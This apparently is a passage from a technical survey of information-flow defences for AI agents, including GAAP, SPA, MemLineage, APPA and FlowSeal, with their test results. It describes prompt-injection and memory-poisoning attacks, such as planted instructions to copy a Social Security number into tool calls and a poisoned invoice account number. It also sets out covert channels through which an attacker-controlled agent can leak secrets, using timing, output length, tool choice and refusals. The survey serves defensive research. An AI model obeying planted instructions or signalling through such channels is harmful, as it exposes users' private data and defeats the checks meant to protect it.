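Data can also come back from an outside service that received it in an earlier task. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe GAAP, which they built partly to catch this. They assume that an attacker sees every prompt and controls everything the model writes, so GAAP treats the model provider as another outside party.

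GAAP also treats the user's request as public, so users refer to their data by name instead of typing the values, as in "Given my age, am I eligible to vote in the United States?" The values are in a private data store that the model can't read, and the model sees only their names, such as "date of birth". If a task needs a value that isn't in the store, GAAP asks the user for it.

A second store holds permissions, each of which allows or denies one recipient one item of data. The store starts empty, and when GAAP finds no entry for a recipient and item, it pauses the agent and asks the user. It saves the answer unless the user allows the disclosure just once.

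To find out what a call would disclose, GAAP has the model write a Python program for the task. GAAP marks every value from the private store and every tool result with its source, then analyzes which marks can reach each outgoing call. If the model has to read an intermediate result before it can continue, the program sends it the text through a special call, which needs permission like any other disclosure. Queries to the quarantined model also need permission. In the invoice case, the account number could go to the payment service, but it could enter a prompt only if the clerk had allowed the model provider to have it.

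### A passport number that comes back

Stanley and colleagues use the example of a user who checks in for a flight and later asks for the confirmation. Suppose the user also wants the agent to email that confirmation to a hotel:

1. During check-in, the program looks up the passport number by name. GAAP asks whether the airline may have it, and the user agrees.
2. GAAP stores the permission. It also adds an entry to its disclosure log with the item, the recipient, the time and the details of the call.
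3. In the next task, the program fetches the confirmation from the airline. GAAP marks the reply as coming from the airline.
4. Before the email goes out, GAAP checks the log for everything the airline has received and finds the passport number.
5. The permission store has no entry for the passport number and the hotel, so GAAP asks the user.

If the program tried to show the confirmation to the model, GAAP would check the same item against the model provider. GAAP doesn't have to recognize the number in the reply, so the check still works when the number is in an unusual format. However, GAAP may ask about a number the reply doesn't contain.

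Descriptions of each tool, which Stanley and colleagues call annotations, reduce these unnecessary questions. An annotation can specify that an airline may return a passport number but never a password. Without one, GAAP assumes that a service may return anything it has ever received. Annotations also define the recipient of an email as the address, not the email service, so GAAP can ask about sharing `feedback.txt` with one person instead of sharing all files with everyone. But GAAP relies on the annotations being correct. If one wrongly specified that the airline never returns a passport number, GAAP would let the number through without asking.

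The log covers only data sent through GAAP. If the user had typed the passport number into the airline's website, GAAP would still request permission before sharing the airline's reply, but the request couldn't mention the passport number.

GAAP records who may receive a data item but not for what purpose. If the user allows it to give an airline their passport number for check-in, it can send the number in every later call to that airline until the user revokes the permission. MNC's contracts are stricter on this point because they include a purpose, a lifetime and a rule on saving to memory.

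### How GAAP did in tests

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with GPT-5 on 20 tasks of their own and on AgentDojo. They compared it with an unprotected agent, a second model that judges each call, and two earlier systems, Conseca and CaMeL. Conseca has an isolated model write a policy for each task, and CaMeL, like GAAP, tracks data through generated code. The attack in the last column was an instruction for the agent to add the user's Social Security number to every tool call.

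| System | Own tasks completed | AgentDojo tasks completed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 81.0% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Model as judge | 75.0% | 69.8% | 15% |
| Conseca | 72.0% | 45.3% | 0% |
| CaMeL, one attempt | not tested | 64.6% | not tested |
| GAAP | 76.0% | 64.6% | 0% |

GAAP also stopped two other attacks. One put the user's phone number into every email, and the judge and Conseca each blocked it only some of the time. The other used the Social Security number in place of the phone number. It applied to only two tasks, and neither the judge nor Conseca blocked it. GAAP tracks values by name, so it can identify the Social Security number even when the email presents it as a phone number.

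The perfect score follows from the design, as long as the user reads the questions and the annotations are right. Stanley and colleagues report no significant loss of usefulness, which is fair for their own tasks. On AgentDojo, however, GAAP's task completion rate was 15.5 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's.

GAAP needed 55 permissions for the 20 tasks and grouped them into 39 requests to the user, while Conseca made five requests. With the permission store emptied after each task, GAAP needed 85 permissions in 58 requests, so remembering the answers cut both by about a third. New users would still face about two requests per task. Tasks took only 13% longer on average than with the unprotected agent, and model fees were slightly lower.

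GAAP protects only confidentiality. Planted text can still change what the agent does, as long as no data reaches a recipient without permission.

### SPA and the stored invoice

*SPA* labels stored results for both confidentiality and trust. In its main example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. An attacker has put their own account number in the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice.

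SPA stores Monday's result as a value, a label and a description. The planning model writes the description before any tool runs, so it can't contain the account number. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only the description and writes a complete plan, including a step that retrieves the stored value. A checker restores Monday's label and examines the whole plan before anything runs. It rejects the payment because the account number came from an untrusted invoice and the payment tool accepts only trusted data. It also rejects any plan that would send a confidential value to a tool that isn't allowed to receive it.

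To test this, *SPA* split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests:

| What the planner saw of stored results | Label checks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions only | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding stored values lowered task completion by only 3.4 percentage points, while the label checks lowered it by another 27. Most of that second loss came from the trust rule, which rejects many ordinary tasks that act on outside data. A company mainly worried about re-entry could therefore hide stored values with a fairly small loss in completion and apply the trust rule only to its riskiest actions. The loss from hiding values depends on the work, though. On the banking tasks, completion was 81.3% with the values visible to the planner and 56.2% with them hidden.

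The planner in *SPA*'s tests was a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and the attacks rarely worked even without label checks. *SPA* acknowledges that its tests barely cover text planted in memory for later use. The tests also count the attacker's successes, not the confidential values that reached a model, so the evidence for SPA's confidentiality rules comes mostly from its design.

### MemLineage and the origin of a memory

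MemLineage guards only against planted instructions. It signs each memory entry with its writer's key and records which earlier entries the model had in view when it wrote the new one. Each of these parents gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for its influence. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry *c* takes the worst level among its influential parents *p*:

*trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }*

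Here *τ* is the threshold for influence. If a web page influences a note and the note influences a summary, each by more than *τ*, the summary still counts as external. The agent may read the summary, but the broker refuses a payment that relies on it.

In a scripted test with three attacks, signatures alone stopped only the one that used entries from an unregistered writer. *MemLineage* stopped all three, including one in which the agent itself summarized the planted text. In a live test with GPT-5.3 Codex, the agent tried to carry out the planted action in 5 of 20 runs without protection and in none with MemLineage.

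The record of origins can weaken over several rewrites. If a judging model gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the previous link's weight, the fifth link has a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the entry loses its label at that link and counts as trusted.

*MemLineage* explicitly leaves the exposure of private memories out of scope. Retrieved entries enter the prompt in full with a trust tag, and an account number that the clerk saved would have the highest one. The same record could carry confidentiality labels, but a weight threshold would be riskier for them, because an account number may be a tiny part of a long summary and get a low weight even though every digit is still there. Counting every entry the model saw as a full source would be safer, and is also MemLineage's simplest setting.

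### Who was present when the agent learned it

A memory store shared by several people needs its own confidentiality rule. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a search over shared memory returned another user's entries. Either separating the store by user or checking each entry's owner blocked this.

An owner's name isn't always enough. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, notes that it can't distinguish what someone said in private from what they said in a group. Liu's system instead records who was present when the agent learned a fact. It adds a memory *m* to the prompt only if

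*current viewers ⊆ audience(m)*

Suppose the clerk and a vendor agree on a discount in a private chat with the assistant. The assistant can use that fact the next time the two of them talk, but not in a group chat that includes another vendor. If the system can't tell who is present, it lets the assistant use only public facts.

No forbidden fact entered the prompt in any of 79 synthetic scenarios. Liu attributes this to the rule itself and calls the evidence preliminary. Summaries are again difficult because some combine facts from several conversations without recording which came from where. The system withholds those summaries from everyone except the assistant's owner. The system also blocks some harmless uses. For example, if two vendors learned the same fact separately, the assistant still can't mention it when both are present.

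Liu counts only participants in the conversation as viewers. As with FIDES, a company that treats its model provider as an outsider would have to add the provider as a viewer.

### Restrictions that only grow

When labels survive every rewrite and combined labels never become less restrictive, an agent that keeps its memory for months ends up with more and more text it can't use. GAAP has a similar problem, because its log keeps growing and every item a service receives can add a question about that service's later replies.

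*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this build-up, known as label creep, in groups of agents. The simulation used random tasks made of linked tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data, and did not involve a language model. It measured the share of calls that introduced such data or ran under a restricted label.

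Passing data through a central coordinator restricted more calls than direct links did, because the coordinator picked up the label of everything it forwarded. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the share of restricted calls was about 5 percentage points higher. Using more agents reduced the share, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But direct links between all agents become harder to monitor as agents are added, since five agents need 10 links and 20 agents need 190. Even the best arrangement left many calls restricted, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design can't replace declassification.

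*AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory separately so that one memory's restrictions don't apply to the others. In its example, a session contains a public preference, a private email and a web excerpt, and a single label for the whole session would mark all three as both secret and untrusted. The separate labels still combine once the memories enter the same prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each source. "The invoice is under $5,000" would then be less restricted than the invoice itself, though the estimate could be wrong.

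### Ways to lift a restriction

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that once a label blocks a disclosure, further reading cannot unblock it. Their system therefore offers the agent specific ways to proceed, such as doing the sensitive reading in a temporary copy of the conversation. The copy starts with the same label, picks up further restrictions as it reads, and can return a value in a fixed format before the system discards the copy. In the invoice case, a copy could answer the earlier yes-or-no question about the private note. The original conversation keeps its label if the company has decided that such an answer is safe to release. The copy is still a prompt, so whichever provider runs the model receives the note.

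APPA can also ask a person or a fixed rule to approve one exact call. The approval leaves the label unchanged and doesn't carry over to the next call. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly ties each release to the exact content and recipient. These one-time approvals are narrow, but someone has to keep giving them.

On 20 office scenarios that Kravchenko and colleagues designed, APPA completed 88% to 90% of runs, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without the temporary copies and to 35% without the suggested ways forward. APPA did worse on the memory tasks of another benchmark, completing 71 of 150 runs. A FIDES setup that didn't check what went from memory to the user completed all 150, but when the prompt encouraged agents to follow embedded instructions, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against that setup.

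A system can also use a model to decide what to release. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate checker compares the proposed output with the private records behind it, and the system consults the data's owner only when a real decision remains. This could remove the source's label from a harmless summary. But the models in the BodhiPromptShield tests judged such cases poorly.

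Deleting old data would remove the need to restrict it, but deletion has to reach every summary and note made from it. According to *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), nobody can yet certify complete deletion for long-running agents. A record of origins like MemLineage's would at least show which entries to look for. The model server may also keep cached data from discarded turns. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25, but a company that uses an outside provider usually can't do that itself.

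## What can still leak when the broker works as designed?

A broker can keep the vendor's private note out of prompts and emails, but the approver may still infer its contents from what the assistant does. Leaks can be explicit or implicit. In an explicit flow, a program copies a value, or something computed from it, to a place where an observer can read it. In an implicit flow, the value determines which steps the program takes, and the observer infers the value from those steps.

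### Copying and inference

Suppose a quarantined model reads the note and returns yes or no for whether the note reports a problem, and the company's policy lets the assistant act on the answer. The assistant sends the approver a standard approval request if the answer is no, or a standard notice that the invoice is on hold if it is yes. Neither message contains anything from the note, but an approver who receives the hold notice can tell that the note reports a problem.

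Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking of the kind FIDES uses can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out copying but allows this kind of inference. Let *d₁* and *d₂* be two versions of the company's data that look the same to the approver and differ only in the note. Let *g* be the combined effect of one fixed series of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

*if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)*

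where ≈ means "looks the same to the observer". Sending the approval request has the same effect whatever the note says, and so does sending the notice, so both pass. The condition doesn't cover which of the two the assistant sends.

Non-interference is the stronger property. It compares complete runs, including the agent's choices. A run on *d₁* must look the same to the approver as a run on *d₂*, which is not the case in the invoice example.

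Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy because they consider non-interference too restrictive. Enforcing non-interference would essentially mean that once an agent might have read confidential data, it can't call any tool whose effects are visible to people who aren't allowed to read that data. After opening the invoice, the assistant couldn't write to the approver, even to pass on the vendor name and the amount. Web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks data in Android apps, make the same compromise.

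Others have kept non-interference as a goal. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves a form of the property for it. To prevent a forbidden flow, the software may block a program partway through. The proof is also "termination-insensitive", meaning that it ignores what an observer can learn from a program that never finishes. *PACE* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls, uses non-interference only as a standard for comparison and doesn't claim to meet it. Under that standard, if two situations differ only in a secret, an observer should be able to tell their outputs apart by at most a small margin.

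A company can also close a single leak by making the visible steps identical. The assistant could send the approval request in both cases and report the problem only to the clerk. The approver then learns nothing about the note, but may approve an invoice that the company is about to dispute.

### How small answers add up

Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities if each answer halves the number remaining. An observer who knows only that a hidden invoice amount is below $10,240 can use ten such answers to narrow it to a $10 range.

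Ten visible choices between two tools can leak as much as text answers if each choice depends on a suitable question about the amount. A cumulative budget like MNC's can prevent this if the broker also counts actions against it. Once the agent has used up its budget, it has to stop or ask a person, even if the next question is harmless.

An outsider can also learn from what an agent leaves unchanged. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes an attack in which an attacker shares a page of true and invented records about a person and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the attacker can tell which records are true by seeing which ones remain. The attacker has to know enough to include some true records on the page.

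The paper tested this attack in 105 scenarios with three runs each. An agent with only a detailed privacy procedure in its prompt leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 2.3% under the paper's own system, FlowSeal. FlowSeal intercepts every attempt to write or share something and runs its checker on the proposed change unless the recipient is already approved.

This protection makes the agent more reluctant to share in general. In tests where the person concerned would consent if asked, the agent with FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the requested records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defenses. It delivered fewer mainly because it asked for consent less often.

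### Refusals and errors

A broker's refusals enter the prompt like any other error. When FIDES blocks a call, a notice of the block replaces the tool's result.

If the broker compares only labels, the model learns from a refusal something about who may read the data, but nothing about the value. A refusal reveals a fact about the value when the broker checks the value to make its decision. Suppose the assistant submits a hidden amount to three approvers whose limits are $1,000, $5,000 and $20,000. If the broker refuses the first request and accepts the other two, the amount is between $1,000 and $5,000.

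Errors can leak data the same way. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that an error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit each time the program runs. They suggest returning success and failure in the same structured form and with the same timing, but they haven't tested this. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, gives the example of a storage quota error, which can show how much the system has stored. Its remedy is to ensure that no operation's behavior depends on the total, which presumably means providing enough spare storage.

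SecureClaw's refusals use fixed templates with a reason code and a suggested next step. FlowSeal's checker returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, with no explanation that could reveal the records.

A one-word verdict can leak information, though it carries at most one bit, while a choice among four reason codes can carry two. FlowSeal's checker reads the protected records to reach its verdict, so every BLOCKED suggests that the proposed text matches something in them. This matters little in FlowSeal itself, where the agent has already read the records. But if a broker used such a checker to guard an account number that the model had never seen, an attacker who controlled the model could submit guesses and learn from the verdicts. FlowSeal also gives the agent a function that identifies which protected records a text contains, which would make guessing easier.

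SecureClaw's longer refusals may therefore reveal less, as long as the reason code depends only on the request and the policy. Ma and Schmid don't prove a limit on how much a long series of policy decisions and refusal templates can reveal, because their proof treats both as information the agent is allowed to have.

A broker could limit how often an agent may retry after a refusal, but honest agents need those retries. Under attack, FlowSeal's agents made 57.1 model calls per run, compared with 46.7 without a defense, because they had to reword blocked messages. Latency also rose by 37%. Agents would also complete far fewer tasks if a bare refusal replaced SecureClaw's suggestions. In a sample of 30 AgentLeak tasks, they completed 66.7% with the suggestions and 40.0% without them.

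A model can also reveal a secret by refusing to repeat text that matches it, because the refusal confirms the match. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) found in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that two of the three models they examined sometimes refused because the text matched a secret in their prompt.

### How much a summary reveals

SecureClaw's planning summaries release information on purpose, and Ma and Schmid prove a bound on how much they help an observer. The proof imagines a game with two possible values for each protected item. The observer sees the summaries of either all the first values or all the second values, and has to say which. An advantage of 0 means that the observer can only guess, and 1 means that the observer is always right. For *m* reads,

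*advantage ≤ min(1, Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) + 2 × (min(1, q × N / 2^κ) + ε)*

Each *Δ* measures how different the two summaries are in one read. It is 0 if they are always identical and 1 if the observer can always tell them apart. The second part is the earlier bound on guessing reference IDs, *q × N / 2^κ*, plus a small allowance *ε* because the IDs come from a formula and aren't perfectly random. With 128-bit IDs this part is negligible, so the total depends almost entirely on the summaries.

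The bound relies on several assumptions:

- The rules for making summaries are fixed.
- Nothing secret carries over from one read to the next, apart from the summaries themselves. This is why the tokens that replace account numbers start afresh with every read.
- Every read of sensitive data goes through the gateway.
- The gateway has correctly identified the protected fields.

To see what the rules do in practice, Ma and Schmid compared 122 pairs of inputs, each differing in one sensitive place. These are some of the results:

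| What differed | Pairs | Summaries differed |
|---|---|---|
| The other party's bank account number | 12 | No |
| An email sender's address | 10 | No |
| Free text within the first 512 characters | 12 | Yes |
| Free text after the first 512 characters | 8 | No |
| One of the first eight items in a list | 8 | Yes |
| The other party's name in a transaction | 6 | Yes |

The summaries differed in 35 of the 122 pairs, an average *Δ* of 0.287. Ma and Schmid warn that this average describes their test set and isn't a limit for other data. For any one pair, *Δ* is either 0 or 1, because the rules always produce the same summary from the same input. If two invoices differ only in the account number, the model receives the same summary for both. If they differ in the first line of the private note, *Δ* is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing for that pair.

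A *Δ* of 1 doesn't show how much the model learned. A summary that reveals only whether an invoice is urgent and one that reproduces the entire note both get a 1 if the two inputs differ in urgency. The bound is therefore most useful for checking which fields stay hidden. A company can reduce *Δ* to 0 by releasing only metadata, such as a document's type and size, but then the assistant can't tell which approver to ask.

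### Timing

Explicit secrecy doesn't cover the timing or size of network packets, which people outside the company can sometimes measure. *Whisper Leak* (2025) infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carry the model's reply. An observer doesn't get an account number that the broker has withheld, but may still learn that the prompt was about, say, a payment dispute. Sending the reply all at once would remove most of this pattern, but the user would wait longer for the first words.

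Another timing leak comes from providers reusing stored computation when prompts begin with the same text. If a provider shares this computation among customers, the response starts sooner when a prompt begins like another customer's. A customer can use this difference to test guesses about the other customer's text.

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) have the provider's gateway delay the reply so that its timing looks like that of a prompt with nothing stored. In tests with 500 text samples and three models, this reduced the attacker's success to nearly that of random guessing. Customers lose some of the speed gained from the stored work, but the delay was much shorter than with earlier defenses, which restrict sharing. Only the provider can install this, so a company's own broker can protect a value only by leaving it out of the prompt.

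An agent under an attacker's control can also leak data through deliberate signals. *AgenticOS* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, lists four channels for this: the time between calls, the length of an output, whether the agent calls a tool, and which of several acceptable wordings it uses. The paper acknowledges that no design can remove these channels completely. It proposes sending requests in fixed time windows, padding outputs to a standard size, requiring templates and limiting the number of calls. Each measure reduces how much an agent can signal, but also slows it down or restricts what it can write. These measures are probably worthwhile for payroll data, but much less so for ordinary correspondence.

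### When the trusted parts fail

These guarantees assume that the labels are correct, every request goes through the broker, and nobody has taken over the broker. The first assumption failed in the tests where SecureClaw missed some protected fields. Ma and Schmid also tried a cautious fallback that identifies protected fields from the structure of the records alone. It leaked nothing in 996 scenarios, and agents still completed 85.9% of the tasks. The fallback works for records with named fields but is unlikely to help with a folder of letters. Correct labels aren't enough on their own, as the Copilot fault with Sent Items and Drafts showed.

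The second assumption fails if an agent can reach a tool or a database directly. Ma and Schmid recommend keeping a complete list of the interfaces that can act on the outside world, so someone has to review each new tool before the agent may use it. Rules can also miss part of a request that does go through the broker. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested a policy on 22 selected actions. The policy allowed all 14 legitimate actions and blocked all 6 prohibited ones, but missed both cases chosen to exploit its blind spots. In one of them, it checked where the request was going but not the sensitive text inside. Checking the content can catch such a case, but is subject to the detection errors described earlier.

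If an attacker takes over the broker itself, the damage depends on which part they control. Ma and Schmid describe the consequences for SecureClaw:

| Part under the attacker's control | What fails |
|---|---|
| Gateway | Confidentiality, because the gateway handles the raw data. It can also misstate requests. |
| Data store | Confidentiality of everything stored |
| Policy engine | Control over actions, and the privacy of the requests it checks |
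| Executor | All control over actions, and possibly the confidentiality of the values it resolves |

One partial defense for the policy engine is to split each check between two separate services, using cryptography that prevents either one from seeing the action itself. A check then takes about 149 milliseconds instead of the usual 15, which is still short compared with a typical model call. But both services have to follow the rules and must not combine their data. If an attacker takes over one and submits false results, the system can no longer guarantee that it blocks forbidden actions.

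There is no equivalent for the gateway, which has to read the raw invoice to decide what to hide. Ma and Schmid recommend securing these components more strictly, keeping their keys apart and having an independent system monitor them. A small accounts department may find that harder than running the assistant.
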